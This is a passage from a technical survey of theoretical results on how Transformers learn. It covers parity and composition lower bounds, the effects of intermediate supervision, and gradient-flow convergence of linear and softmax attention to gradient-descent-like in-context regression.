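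The theorem covers only learners that receive averaged gradients with errors, and the difficulty comes from this usual way of training rather than from parity itself. Gaussian elimination finds the hidden subset from about $d$ examples, because parity is a linear equation in arithmetic modulo 2. Kim and Suzuki also point to a 2020 result by Abbe and Sandon that neural networks trained with stochastic gradient descent can solve parity in polynomial time.

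### The same obstacle in composing functions

The argument extends from gradients to statistical queries. In such a query, the learner picks any function of an example and its label, and receives the function's average to within a tolerance $\tau$. A gradient averaged over $M$ examples is roughly a query with $\tau = 1/\sqrt{M}$.

Wang, Nichani and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data*, prove a lower bound of this kind for a task that combines the prompt with stored knowledge. The prompt lists $k$ random permutations $\sigma_1, \dots, \sigma_k$ of $N$ items, and the weights must store $k$ hidden permutations $\pi_1, \dots, \pi_k$. Given a starting item $x$, the model has to output

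$$(\sigma_k \circ \pi_k \circ \cdots \circ \sigma_1 \circ \pi_1)(x).$$

Their everyday example is a prompt with the facts that John plays quarterback and that the football game is on Sunday. To work out when John plays, the model has to supply the missing fact that quarterbacks play football.

If $k$ is a power of two, a Transformer with $\log_2 k + 1$ softmax attention layers can compose $k$ hops exactly. The first layer computes every single hop $\sigma_i \circ \pi_i$. Each later layer joins neighbouring stretches, doubling their length, so 16 hops take five layers. But a learner that uses statistical queries and sees only the final answers needs either $N^{\Omega(k)}$ queries or a tolerance of $N^{-\Omega(k)}$, where $\Omega(k)$ stands for at least a constant times $k$. About $kN \log N$ examples would contain enough information to learn the task.

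Partial knowledge of the hidden permutations barely improves accuracy in this task. Suppose a guess matches each permutation on $a$ of the $N$ items. Because the $\sigma_i$ are random, each hop multiplies the guess's advantage over chance by $(a-1)/(N-1)$. With five items and three correct per permutation, the advantage halves at every hop. After 16 hops, the guess beats the 20% chance level by about 0.001 percentage points, which gives an optimiser almost no signal to follow.

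### Intermediate steps and easier examples

Both lower bounds no longer apply once the training data contain more than final answers. Kim and Suzuki split the product of $k$ bits into a tree of pairwise products. For $k = 8$, the model first multiplies four pairs of bits, then two pairs of results, then the last pair. A one-layer Transformer generates the $k - 1$ products one at a time, and each output is added to its input, as in chain-of-thought reasoning. Its attention depends only on token positions. A fixed feedforward function turns the average of two bits into their product. This is possible because the average is $\pm 1$ if the bits agree and 0 if they differ.

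The loss includes the error on every intermediate product. When teacher forcing also gives the model the correct earlier products at each step, a single gradient step from zero weights is enough to learn any hidden subset, given slightly more than $d^2$ examples. If the correct product at some step is $x_\alpha x_\beta$, its correlation with the product of a candidate pair is 1 for the right pair and close to 0 for every other pair. The gradient on the two right attention weights is then of order $1/d^2$, which is large enough to detect with a polynomial number of examples, and the gradient on the wrong weights is smaller by a power of $d$.

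Without teacher forcing, early mistakes spoil all later steps. Kim and Suzuki prove that $\log_2 k$ updates still suffice if the model uses extra unlabelled strings to detect uninformative results and blanks out any step that builds on them. The training procedure also rounds the weights to integers after each update, and its loss still uses the correct intermediate products.

They trained four versions on 100,000 strings of 64 bits, with the following results for $k = 32$:

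| Training method | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Final answer only | no progress, even with several layers |
| Intermediate products in the loss | intermediate loss fell, final answer stayed at chance |
| Intermediate products and teacher forcing | solved |
| Intermediate products and consistency filter | solved |

Whoever writes down the intermediate products must already know the hidden subset, so the theorem shows how a Transformer can learn a known decomposition but not how it could discover one. This limitation matters less for regression, because anyone can compute gradient descent's intermediate estimates and use them for step supervision.

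Wang and colleagues need only shorter versions of the same problem for their curriculum, which starts with single hops, then moves to two hops, four hops and so on. Each stage takes one gradient step on the attention weights and one on the output layer. The number of examples required grows like $k^4 N^6$, up to logarithmic factors, instead of exponentially in $k$.

Training on all lengths at once works too. As long as an earlier layer spreads its attention evenly over all tokens, its output contains no information and the next layer's gradient is zero. The layers therefore learn in the right order without a schedule. Both proofs fix the value matrices to a pattern copied from the hand-made construction, so training only has to find the attention patterns and the output layer.

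A standard Transformer encoder with feedforward layers, trained with Adam, also showed the effect. It did not learn four-fold composition from four-fold examples alone, but it succeeded with 100,000 examples that mixed one, two and four hops.

### The cost of computing the best weights

Even with exact gradients, the best weights might be hard to compute. In *Optimality and NP-Hardness of Transformers in Learning Markovian Dynamical Functions*, Ding, Lu and colleagues (2025) claim that they are for one layer of linear attention. Each example in their prompts is a chain of $d + 1$ zeros and ones, where each state depends randomly on the one before. The first $d$ states are the input and the last is the label. The transition probabilities change from prompt to prompt, so the model must infer them from the examples.

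The loss depends only on the last row $b$ of $P$ and the first $d$ columns $a_1, \dots, a_d$ of $Q$, and only through products of an entry of $b$ with an entry of some $a_j$. Ding and colleagues treat the coefficients built from these products as free variables and collect them in a vector $X$. The loss is strictly convex in $X$, so it has a single minimiser $X^*$, and they give a formula for it.

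Their theorem states that, given $X^*$, finding weights $b$ and $a_1, \dots, a_d$ that produce it is NP-hard as $d$ grows, which would rule out a polynomial-time method unless P = NP. The proof starts from the NP-complete problem of deciding whether two hyperplanes can separate two sets of points so that one set occupies exactly three of the four regions. The theorem does not cover gradient descent on the loss, approximate solutions, softmax or several layers.

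Even this narrow statement looks too strong. For each $j$, the entries of $X$ are the coefficients of the quadratic polynomial $(b^\top z)(a_j^\top z)$ in the variables $z_1, \dots, z_{d+1}$. Such a polynomial splits into two linear factors in only one way, apart from their order and scale. Factoring one nonzero polynomial therefore leaves at most two candidates for $b$, up to scale, which can be tested on the remaining columns. Both steps take polynomial time. The proof sketch fixes some weights and chooses the coefficients of the products to encode the geometric problem. This shows that a broader class of bilinear problems is hard, but not necessarily that this system is.

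A more solid obstacle is that suitable weights may not exist. There are $(d+1)^2$ relevant weights but $d(d+1)(d+2)/2$ entries in $X$, so for $d = 4$ there are 25 weights and 60 entries. Ding and colleagues give an example with longer chains in which no weights produce $X^*$. This is a limit on what one layer can express. In their experiments with three possible states, accuracy rose from 0.55 with one layer to 0.98 with three layers.

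The difficulty does not arise in linear regression with independent Gaussian inputs. Ding and colleagues point out that each column's part of $X^*$ then has only one nonzero entry, and one can solve for the weights directly.

### Sample bounds and tests on trained models

The volume argument can also work in favour of learning. *From Expressivity to Sample Complexity* (Rizvi-Martel, Bhattamishra and colleagues, 2026) applies it to C-RASP, a small programming language whose programs compile into Transformers. A C-RASP program combines logical operations with counts of the earlier positions that satisfy a condition. For instance, it can check whether brackets are balanced by comparing the numbers of opening and closing brackets.

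A learner called "guess and check" draws each weight at random from a finite set of $Q$ values, and repeats this until the model makes no errors on the training data. If a small Transformer can run a program, a larger Transformer can contain the small one, and only some number $C$ of the larger model's weights need particular values. A random draw then succeeds with probability at least $Q^{-C}$, and about $C \log(Q)/\varepsilon$ examples are enough for an error below $\varepsilon$ with high probability. For a fixed program, $C$ grows with depth times width, whereas the total number of weights grows with depth times width squared.

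This bounds the number of examples but not the computing time. For the bracket program, the formula for $C$ gives more than 13,000 weights even in the narrowest model, so the guaranteed probability of success per guess is below $2^{-13000}$. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues prove nothing about gradient descent and report no experiments.

Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026), in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, compared the predictions of seven theories with what small Transformers learned on 19 tasks. Six of the theories concern expressivity, and the seventh is the sensitivity theory of Hahn and Rofin. Predictions that a task is hard held up much better than predictions that it is easy. The theory based on threshold circuits, a class of shallow circuits that can simulate Transformers, predicts that 17 of the tasks are easy, but the four-layer models learned only eight of them. The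 models failed on both tasks that the theory predicts are hard.

PARITY was one of the tasks that the models failed to learn. With strings of eight bits and 65,536 training examples, accuracy on the training data itself was between 49.7% and 59.1%. Only 256 different strings of that length exist, and a model this size could memorise the answers to all of them, so Altabaa and colleagues attribute the failure to optimisation. They suspect that sensitivity comes closest to the cause. The gradient bound is too weak to explain the failure, because eight bits have only 256 possible subsets, and the bound therefore permits an informative part as large as one sixteenth of the gradient.

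Other results fit the analysis of composition. The models learned to follow one link in a sequence, but they learned to follow two only at length eight and never learned to follow three. Models also failed to learn to check whether a graph contains a given edge until Altabaa and colleagues supervised the model on every edge, not just the final answer. MAJORITY was easy to learn, and some models trained on up to 32 bits still solved it at 256.

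Five pretrained language models also failed on PARITY at 128 bits when they had to answer without reasoning. GPT-5 solved most of the tasks at that length with reasoning switched on. Writing out intermediate steps lets a Transformer compute more functions, so this improvement does not isolate the effect of training.

### Why regression is different

The parity argument depends on a huge number of uncorrelated targets, but at most $d$ linear functions of $d$ independent inputs can be uncorrelated with one another. With $d = 64$, the same bound means the informative part can make up as much as one eighth of the gradient, compared with less than a billionth for parity. A partly correct guess also helps with linear functions. Getting half the entries of $w$ right and setting the rest to zero removes half the average squared error, whereas a guess that includes only half of a hidden parity subset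 does no better than chance.

In-context regression is even easier in this respect, because training only has to find a procedure that works for every $w$, not $w$ itself.

The bias towards insensitive functions also does little to hinder learning one step of gradient descent in context. The step averages over the $n$ examples, so changing one example shifts the prediction by order $1/n$, which is roughly the influence that softmax attention with bounded weights gives to one of $n$ tokens. None of this proves that training succeeds, and there are further obstacles to training models with several separate layers.

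## One layer of linear attention: training reaches one step of gradient descent

Theorists know which weights minimize the population loss for one layer of linear attention, and they have proved that gradient flow reaches those weights from many starting points. The main results concern the noiseless linear regression prompts described earlier, except that the Gaussian inputs may have any covariance matrix $\Lambda$ shared by all prompts.

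### What the best weights compute

*One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma, 2023) proved that for independent standard Gaussian inputs, every global minimiser makes the layer take exactly one gradient descent step from zero. Ahn and colleagues had posted the same result slightly earlier. They also covered correlated inputs, for which the best layer takes one step of preconditioned gradient descent.

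A symmetry argument shows why. The prediction depends only on the last row of $P$, written $(b^\top, p)$, and on the first $d$ columns of $Q$, which consist of a $d \times d$ block $A$ with a row $c^\top$ below it. Let $r = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i y_i x_i$, and let $\hat\Lambda = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i x_i x_i^\top$ be the covariance of the prompt's own inputs. With a positive sign for the prediction, multiplying out the layer gives

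$$\hat y = r^\top (pA + b c^\top)\, x_q \;+\; b^\top \hat\Lambda A\, x_q \;+\; \frac{p}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n y_i^2\; c^\top x_q.$$

If $w$ changes sign, so do the labels, the vector $r$ and the correct answer, but the second and third terms stay the same. Because $w$ and $-w$ are equally likely, those two terms don't help predict the answer and can only increase the loss. Setting $b = c = 0$ removes them. This doesn't restrict the matrix $pA + bc^\top$, because $p$ and $A$ alone can produce any value it can take.

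The layer then predicts $r^\top B\, x_q$ with $B = pA$, which is one gradient step from zero with preconditioner $B^\top$. The loss is quadratic in $B$ and has a single minimum at $B = \Gamma^{-1}$, where

$$\Gamma = \left(1 + \frac{1}{n}\right)\Lambda + \frac{\mathrm{tr}(\Lambda)}{n}\, I_d$$

and $\mathrm{tr}(\Lambda)$, the trace, is the sum of the variances of the input coordinates. For long prompts $\Gamma$ approaches $\Lambda$, so the preconditioner approaches the inverse covariance. For short prompts it is smaller, because the covariance of a short prompt fluctuates and a full step would amplify the fluctuations. Suppose $\Lambda$ has eigenvalues 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and prompts have 31 examples. The best preconditioner then multiplies the direction with the largest variance by 2.25 instead of 2.5, and the one with the smallest variance by 7.4 instead of 10.

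Mahankali and colleagues allow noise in the labels. With noise of variance $\nu$ and standard Gaussian inputs, their formula for the best step size on the averaged loss $R$ works out to

$$\eta = \frac{n}{n + d + 1 + \nu},$$

so noisier labels call for a shorter step. They also explain why the layer doesn't learn something better. Up to a constant, the loss is the average squared distance between the weight vector the layer effectively uses and the solution of ridge regression, the best possible predictor for noisy labels. But ridge regression requires the inverse of a matrix built from all the inputs in the prompt, which is far too complicated a function for one linear attention layer. A single gradient step is as close as the layer can get.

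The algorithm stays the same for many other kinds of training labels. If a neural network with random Gaussian weights generates the labels in each training prompt, the best layer still takes one gradient step for linear regression. Mahankali and colleagues suggest that the architecture prevents the layer from using the more complex structure of such labels.

### The convergence theorem

These results establish claim 2, that the weights with the lowest loss carry out the algorithm. Zhang, Frei and Bartlett proved that gradient flow reaches them. With $b = c = 0$, the population loss is

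$$\mathcal{L}(p, A) = \tfrac12 \mathrm{tr}(\Lambda) - p\,\mathrm{tr}(\Lambda^2 A^\top) + \tfrac12\, p^2\, \mathrm{tr}(\Gamma \Lambda A \Lambda A^\top).$$

This function is not convex, because $p$ and $A$ multiply each other. The theorem requires training to start at

$$p(0) = \sigma, \qquad A(0) = \sigma\, \Theta\Theta^\top, \qquad b(0) = c(0) = 0,$$

where $\Theta$ is any $d \times d$ matrix with $\lVert \Theta\Theta^\top \rVert_F = 1$ and $\Lambda\Theta \neq 0$. The Frobenius norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. One can get a random start of this kind by multiplying a random matrix by its own transpose and rescaling the product. The scale $\sigma$ must be positive and satisfy

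$$\sigma^2\, \lVert \Gamma \rVert_{op}\, \sqrt{d} < 2,$$

where $\lVert \Gamma \rVert_{op}$ is the largest eigenvalue of $\Gamma$. This is not very restrictive. For $d = 10$, $n = 20$ and uncorrelated inputs with unit variance, any $\sigma$ below about 0.64 will do.

Under these conditions, gradient flow converges to a global minimiser, and the limit does not depend on $\sigma$ or $\Theta$:

$$p \to \lVert \Gamma^{-1} \rVert_F^{1/2}, \qquad A \to \lVert \Gamma^{-1} \rVert_F^{-1/2}\, \Gamma^{-1}.$$

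In the example, $p$ converges to 1.43 and $A$ to 0.45 times the identity. Their product is 0.645, which is $n/(n+d+1)$, the best step size without noise. The trained layer is the construction of von Oswald and colleagues with this step size, apart from how the product is split between $p$ and $A$.

A test prompt may have a different number of examples, $m$. The trained layer then predicts $r^\top \Gamma^{-1} x_q$, where $r$ is now the average of $y_i x_i$ over the $m$ test examples, but $\Gamma$ still contains the training length $n$. For noiseless linear labels, its average squared error is at most

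$$\frac{(d+1)\,\mathrm{tr}(\Lambda)}{m} + \frac{(1 + 2d + d^2\kappa)\,\mathrm{tr}(\Lambda)}{n^2},$$

where $\kappa$ is the condition number of $\Lambda$. Zhang, Frei and Bartlett also cover test prompts with noisy or nonlinear labels, as long as the inputs have the same Gaussian distribution as in training. The error then approaches that of the best linear predictor, with a gap of order $1/m + 1/n^2$. The guarantee fails if the input covariance changes, since the preconditioner is fixed.

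### Why gradient flow does not get stuck

The proof treats the layer as a two-layer linear network with a single hidden unit. The network's inputs are the $d^2$ products of an entry of $r$ with an entry of $x_q$. The hidden unit sums these products, weighted by the entries of $A$, and $p$ multiplies the sum to give the prediction $p\, r^\top A\, x_q$. The symmetry between $w$ and $-w$ also makes the gradients of $b$ and $c$ vanish when both are zero, so they stay zero throughout training.

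Let $G = \Lambda (I - p\,\Gamma A)\Lambda$, which is zero exactly when $pA = \Gamma^{-1}$. Gradient flow then follows

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = p\, G, \qquad \frac{dp}{dt} = \mathrm{tr}(G A^\top).$$

So $p^2$ and $\lVert A \rVert_F^2$ change at the same rate, $2p\,\mathrm{tr}(GA^\top)$. The special initialization makes them equal at time zero, so they stay equal, and neither layer of the small network can vanish while the other grows. Theorists call such layers balanced.

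Next, the proof shows that gradient flow stays away from $p = 0$, where training could stall. If $p = 0$, the model always outputs zero and the loss is $\frac12\mathrm{tr}(\Lambda)$. The condition on $\sigma$ makes the initial loss smaller than that. Since gradient flow never increases the loss, $p$ never reaches zero. Refining this argument gives a positive lower bound on $p$ that holds at all times.

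This bound leads to gradient dominance. The squared gradient is at least $\lVert dA/dt \rVert_F^2 = p^2 \lVert G \rVert_F^2$, and $\lVert G \rVert_F^2$ is at least a positive constant times the remaining loss. With $\mathcal{L}^*$ for the lowest possible loss, the Polyak-Łojasiewicz inequality

$$\lVert \nabla \mathcal{L} \rVert^2 \ge \mu\, (\mathcal{L} - \mathcal{L}^*)$$

therefore holds along the whole path for some $\mu > 0$. Because the loss falls at the rate $\lVert \nabla \mathcal{L} \rVert^2$, the remaining loss shrinks at least as fast as $e^{-\mu t}$. Convergence of the weights follows from balance, which determines how the product $pA = \Gamma^{-1}$ divides between its two factors.

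The constant $\mu$ greatly underestimates the speed of training. For uncorrelated inputs with unit variance, and with $A$ starting as a multiple of the identity, the flow has an exact solution. Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning in Linear Attention*, derived it for layers with any number of heads in the limit of very small initial weights. The step size that the layer has learned by time $t$ is

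$$\eta(t) = \frac{e^{2\sqrt{d}\,t}}{\left(1 + \frac{d+1}{n}\right)\left(e^{2\sqrt{d}\,t} - 1\right) + \frac{\sqrt{d}}{\sigma^2}}.$$

This is an S-shaped curve. The loss stays almost flat while the weights are small, then drops abruptly. With $d = 10$, $n = 20$ and $\sigma = 0.1$, the step size reaches half its final value at $t = 0.84$. The formula for $\mu$ gives 0.0003 in this case, so the theorem guarantees convergence only on a timescale of about 3,300. Starting with weights ten times smaller delays the drop to $t = 1.57$.

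### How good the learned algorithm is

Training succeeds in this model, but one gradient step with a fixed preconditioner is a weak way to solve linear regression. For uncorrelated inputs with unit variance, the exact average squared error of the trained layer is

$$d\left[(1-\eta)^2 + \eta^2\,\frac{d+1}{m}\right], \qquad \eta = \frac{n}{n+d+1}.$$

The part with $(1-\eta)^2$ comes from the shortened step. The rest comes from the random fluctuations of the test prompt's covariance. When the test prompts are as long as the training prompts, the error simplifies to

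$$\frac{d(d+1)}{n+d+1}.$$

For $d = 10$, that is about 3.5 with 20 examples and 1.0 with 100. Always answering zero gives an error of 10, and least squares has no error with ten or more examples. Zhang, Frei and Bartlett's general bound is 8.5 with 20 examples and 1.2 with 100, so it is loose for short prompts and fairly tight for long ones.

A single layer of linear attention needs about 1,090 examples per prompt to reduce the error to 0.1, which is 1% of the error from always answering zero. The 12-layer Transformer of Garg and colleagues did far better on a larger problem. With $d = 20$ and 40 examples, its squared error divided by $d$ was 0.0006, compared with 0.34 for the best single layer.

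The training length and the test length affect the error differently. For $d = 10$, the formula gives:

| Examples per training prompt | Error with 20 test examples | Error with 100 test examples | Error with unlimited test examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3.55 | 1.72 | 1.26 |
| 100 | 4.56 | 0.99 | 0.10 |

A layer trained on prompts with 20 examples has an error of at least 1.26 however many examples the test prompt contains, because its step size is fixed at 0.645, which is too small for long prompts. A layer trained on prompts with 100 examples has a step size of 0.90 and does worse than the first layer on short prompts, where the larger step amplifies sampling fluctuations.

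### Other starting weights

The theorem of Zhang, Frei and Bartlett does not fully establish Claim 3, which requires convergence when every parameter starts at a small random value. In their theorem, $A$ starts as a symmetric matrix without negative eigenvalues, $p$ starts with exactly the same size as $A$, and $b$ and $c$ start at zero. They also leave open whether the result holds for stochastic gradient descent with finite steps.

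Lu, Lu and Nowicki (2024), in *Dynamical Behaviors of the Gradient Flows for In-Context Learning*, drop the conditions on $p$ and $A$ but keep $b = c = 0$. The two squared sizes still change at the same rate, so

$$p^2 - \lVert A \rVert_F^2 = C$$

for a constant $C$ that depends on the start. Every training path therefore stays on one surface in the space of weights. Each surface contains two minimisers, $(p, A)$ and $(-p, -A)$, which make the same predictions.

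The only other critical points, where $p = 0$ and $\mathrm{tr}(\Lambda^2 A) = 0$, are all saddles. If $p$ starts larger in size than $A$, then $C$ is positive, so $p$ can never reach zero and the surface contains no saddles. Otherwise, some paths end at saddles, but the set of starting points that lead there has zero volume. Gradient flow therefore finds a minimiser from almost every starting $p$ and $A$, including many that violate the scale condition.

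The two-weight example from earlier, with loss $\frac12(1-pa)^2$, shows the same pattern. Its bad starts formed the line $p = -a$. For several dimensions and weights close to zero, the bad starts lie near

$$p = -\frac{\mathrm{tr}(\Lambda^2 A)}{\lVert \Lambda^2 \rVert_F}.$$

There the two factors initially push each other towards zero instead of growing together.

With nonzero $b$ and $c$, the loss has more critical points. Lu and colleagues wrote down the full differential equations for any $d$ but analysed only $d = 1$, where the layer has four relevant numbers, $p$, $a$, $b$ and $c$. The loss is lowest where $b = c = 0$ and $pa = 1/\Gamma$, and where $p = a = 0$ and $bc = 1/\Gamma$. Additional saddles, with all four numbers nonzero and $pa = bc$, lie between these solutions. For unit variance and very long prompts, the loss is 0.5 when all weights are zero, about 0.29 at these saddles,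 and 0 at the minimisers.

For $d = 1$, almost no paths end at the additional saddles, because the flow stays on a three-dimensional surface and the paths leading into each saddle fill only a two-dimensional part of it. For $d > 1$, the second kind of solution disappears, because $bc^\top$ is a matrix of rank one and cannot equal $\Gamma^{-1}$. Lu and colleagues did not determine what replaces it, so their analysis does not establish convergence in this case when every parameter starts at a small random value.

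### Separate key and query matrices

All these results merge the key and query matrices into a single matrix $Q$, but practical Transformers train them separately. Zhang, Singh and colleagues studied both versions and found that they learn the same final algorithm through different training dynamics.

In the simplest separate version, head $h$ has a single key vector $k_h$, a single query vector $q_h$ and a value weight $v_h$, and the layer predicts

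$$\hat y = \sum_{h=1}^{H} v_h\, (r^\top k_h)(q_h^\top x_q).$$

With at least $d$ heads, this layer can represent every preconditioner that the merged one can, but its training landscape is much more complicated. If critical points that give identical predictions are counted as one, the merged version has two, one where the model always answers zero and one at the global minimum. The separate version has $2^d$, one for each subset of the eigenvectors of $\Lambda$. At each of them, the layer's preconditioner is optimal along the eigenvectors in that subset and zero along the others.

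Starting from small weights, training visits only $d + 1$ of these points. The model learns one direction at a time, in order of decreasing variance. Each time, the key and query vectors of one head line up with a new eigenvector and grow, and the loss drops abruptly. Between drops, the weights are near a saddle and the loss stays almost constant.

On the plateau after $k$ drops, the layer approximately performs principal component regression, which projects the inputs onto the $k$ directions of largest variance and fits a linear model there. After the last drop it uses all $d$ directions, and its prediction is that of the merged layer. Zhang, Singh and colleagues ran this experiment with $d = 4$, $n = 31$, four heads, and eigenvalues 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Their formula predicts these plateaus:

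| Directions learned | Squared error with 31 examples | Squared error with very long prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.21 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 0.14 | 0 |

In six runs from different random starts, the loss settled near each of the predicted values in turn. Which algorithm the layer learns depends on how long it trains. If training stops too early, the layer has a good preconditioner for some directions and none for the rest.

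The plateaus arise because a head multiplies three small numbers. Once its key and query vectors have aligned with an eigenvector of eigenvalue $\lambda$, all three factors have the same size $v$, which follows

$$\frac{dv}{dt} = \lambda^2 v^2 (1 - \gamma v^3),$$

where $\gamma$ is the corresponding eigenvalue of $\Gamma$. When $v$ is small, the growth rate is proportional to $v^2$, so a start at $v_0$ takes a time of about $1/(\lambda^2 v_0)$ to take off. With $v_0 = 0.01$, that is about 625 for the eigenvalue 0.4 and 10,000 for the eigenvalue 0.1. A merged layer starting at the same scale leaves the neighbourhood of zero after a time of about 25. Making the start ten times smaller multiplies the waiting times of the separate version by ten, whereas it only adds a fixed amount to that of the merged version.

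The merged layer's loss drops only once because all entries of $A$ share the value weight $p$. Once $p$ has grown, every direction receives a large gradient. The same effect shortens the plateaus when each separate head has several key and query vectors. With $d = 8$ and four pairs of vectors per head, Zhang, Singh and colleagues saw clear plateaus only before the first and fifth directions were learned, when a new head had to start growing. The other directions used heads whose value weights were already large.

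The analysis of the separate version is less rigorous than the convergence theorem. Zhang, Singh and colleagues proved what the critical points are, but their equation for $v$ assumes a particular form for the weights, which they based partly on simulations. The assumption fits the simulations closely, and they write that it "provides a good approximation of the true dynamics".

Other work supports the view that each direction is learned separately. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) starts full key and query matrices at a small multiple of the identity. Both matrices keep the eigenvectors of the input covariance throughout training, and only the scale along each eigenvector changes, so each direction has its own equation. In *Exact Learning Dynamics of In-Context Learning in Linear Transformers*, the input covariance also produces separate timescales and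 learning in stages.

The stages and their abrupt drops in loss depend on small initial weights and on the optimiser, not only on the architecture. In experiments by Zhang, Singh and colleagues, larger initial weights shortened all the plateaus, and at the largest scale the loss decayed smoothly from the beginning. Dragutinović and colleagues analysed the same kind of layer under spectral gradient flow, an idealised version of the optimiser Muon, and found that the layer learns all its heads at the same time instead of one after another.

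### A limited number of training prompts

The population loss assumes unlimited prompts, but *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (Bai and Huang, 2026) solves the training dynamics exactly for a fixed set of $N$ prompts. The paper sets the value matrix to the identity, so $p = 1$ and $b = 0$, and trains only $A$ and $c$. The prediction is then linear in the $d(d+1)$ trained weights, so training amounts to ordinary linear regression with one data point per prompt.

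Collect the trained weights in a vector $\theta$. For prompt $j$, let $s_j$ be the vector of numbers that multiply these weights in the prediction, and let $y_j$ now stand for the correct answer to its query. With weight decay of strength $\omega$, a penalty on large weights, gradient flow follows

$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = -H\theta + g, \qquad H = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} s_j s_j^\top + \omega I, \qquad g = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} y_j s_j.$$

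The weights along each eigenvector of $H$ approach their final value exponentially, at a rate equal to the eigenvalue. With fewer prompts than weights, the sum over prompts has an eigenvalue of zero in some directions. The training data don't constrain the weights along those directions, so only weight decay determines them.

Bai and Huang tested the solution with $d = 10$ and 100 examples per prompt, which gives 110 trained weights. With ten training prompts, the layer memorised them, so the training error fell almost to zero while the error on new prompts rose as training continued. With 100 training prompts, the error on new prompts fell steadily. The exact solution matched both simulations. As the number of prompts grew, the learned matrix $A$ came closer to a multiple of the identity, which is the right preconditioner for these uncorrelated inputs.

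They also studied the case with $c = 0$ and no weight decay, which leaves $d^2 = 100$ weights. With exactly 100 prompts, the data determine every weight, but some only barely, since the smallest eigenvalue is about $10^{-7}$. Small errors then have a huge effect along the corresponding eigenvector, and the gap between test and training error peaks. The layer generalises only with more than 100 prompts.

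The number of prompts needed therefore grows roughly like $d^2$, the number of entries in the preconditioner. For $d = 20$, $d^2$ is 400, far fewer than the 32 million prompts Garg and colleagues used to train their much larger model. But Bai and Huang's solution keeps $p$ fixed, which makes the loss convex and removes the saddle at zero, the main difficulty in the convergence theorem. Their solution shows how limited data change the learned preconditioner, but not how they affect the path past the saddle when $p$ and $A$ train together.

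## One layer of softmax attention: what the proofs cover

The convergence theorem for linear attention does not cover softmax attention, which standard Transformers use. Researchers have proved convergence for softmax attention too, but each proof depends on its own assumptions about the prompts, the starting weights or both. Almost all of these proofs cover only a single layer. *Training Dynamics of Softmax Self-Attention* identifies only two multi-layer analyses, both of which train the layers one at a time.

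As before, let $p$ be the value weight and $A$ the $d \times d$ block that compares inputs with the query. If all other weights are zero, a softmax head predicts

$$\hat y = p \sum_{i=1}^n \alpha_i\, y_i, \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{\exp(x_i^\top A x_q)}{\sum_j \exp(x_j^\top A x_q)}.$$

The attention shares $\alpha_i$ sum to one, so the head takes a weighted average of the labels and multiplies it by $p$. Suppose $A = aI$ and the inputs average to zero. For small $a$, $\exp(t)$ is close to $1 + t$, and the prediction is close to one gradient step with step size $pa$. For very large $a$, the head copies the label of whichever example has the largest inner product with the query. For intermediate $a$, it behaves like a kernel method, giving more weight to examples closer to the query. The algorithm a softmax head learns therefore depends largely on how large the scores become during training.

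### Why the linear proof breaks down

The softmax prediction is no longer a polynomial, because its denominator is a sum of exponentials. Its average squared error therefore has no closed form, and proofs must use bounds and approximations.

The scores may also grow forever. Suppose the inputs are $K$ perpendicular unit vectors, each equally common in the prompt, and $p = 1$. The examples that match the query then receive a total share of the attention equal to $e^a/(e^a + K - 1)$. For $K = 10$, this is 10% at $a = 0$, 94% at $a = 5$ and 99.96% at $a = 10$. The prediction is exact only at 100%, which no finite $a$ reaches, so the loss has no minimiser.

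For large $a$ the loss is proportional to $e^{-2a}$, and its slope is twice the loss. If $a$ is the only trained weight, gradient flow gives

$$\frac{d\mathcal{L}}{dt} \approx -4\mathcal{L}^2, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \mathcal{L} \approx \frac{1}{4t}.$$

The squared gradient is proportional to the square of the loss, so gradient dominance fails and the exponential convergence of the linear theorem no longer holds. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Trained via Gradient Descent Can Provably Learn*, prove upper and lower bounds of order $1/T$ after $T$ steps for a related softmax layer. This layer's attention depends only on token positions, and the layer has to learn to average a fixed set of tokens and ignore the rest.

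### Looking up matching examples

Huang, Cheng and Liang (2023), in *In-Context Convergence of Transformers*, gave the first convergence proof for softmax attention on in-context regression. Every input is one of $K$ orthonormal features, and the labels are linear and free of noise. They fix $p = 1$, start $A$ at zero, and run gradient descent with step size $\eta$ on the population loss. If all features are about equally common and $n$ is at least a large polynomial in $K$, the loss comes within $\varepsilon$ of its lowest value after at most about

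$$\frac{K^2 \log K}{\eta} + \frac{K \log(K/\sqrt{\varepsilon})}{\eta\,\varepsilon}$$

steps. During the first part, the matching examples come to receive a substantial share of the attention. The second part is the slow approach to 100%. The lowest loss is not quite zero, because a prompt may happen not to contain the query's feature, but it is exponentially small.

When one feature is far more common than the others, the head learns to answer queries with a rare feature in stages. At first it attends equally to all tokens, so a query with a rare feature mostly receives the common feature's label, which is irrelevant. The gradient that lowers the common feature's score is of order $1/K$, while the one that raises the score of the matching examples is only of order $1/K^2$, so training begins by suppressing the common feature. Once the common feature's score has fallen by about $\frac{1}{2}\log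 K$, the two gradients are of similar size, and growth in the score of the matching examples becomes the main change. Queries with the common feature skip these stages and reach a low error much sooner.

The learned rule is a lookup that averages the labels of the examples with the same input as the query. It also works for values of $w$ that never occurred in training. But a lookup cannot be distinguished from linear regression on this data. The features are perpendicular, so one feature's label does not constrain $w$ in the direction of another, and least squares would return the same answer whenever the query's feature occurs in the prompt.

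A single linear layer does slightly worse on these prompts because its output grows with the number of matches, whereas softmax attention divides by that number. With $K = 10$ and $n = 1{,}000$, there are typically 100 matches, give or take 9.5, so the linear layer's prediction is typically off by almost 10%.

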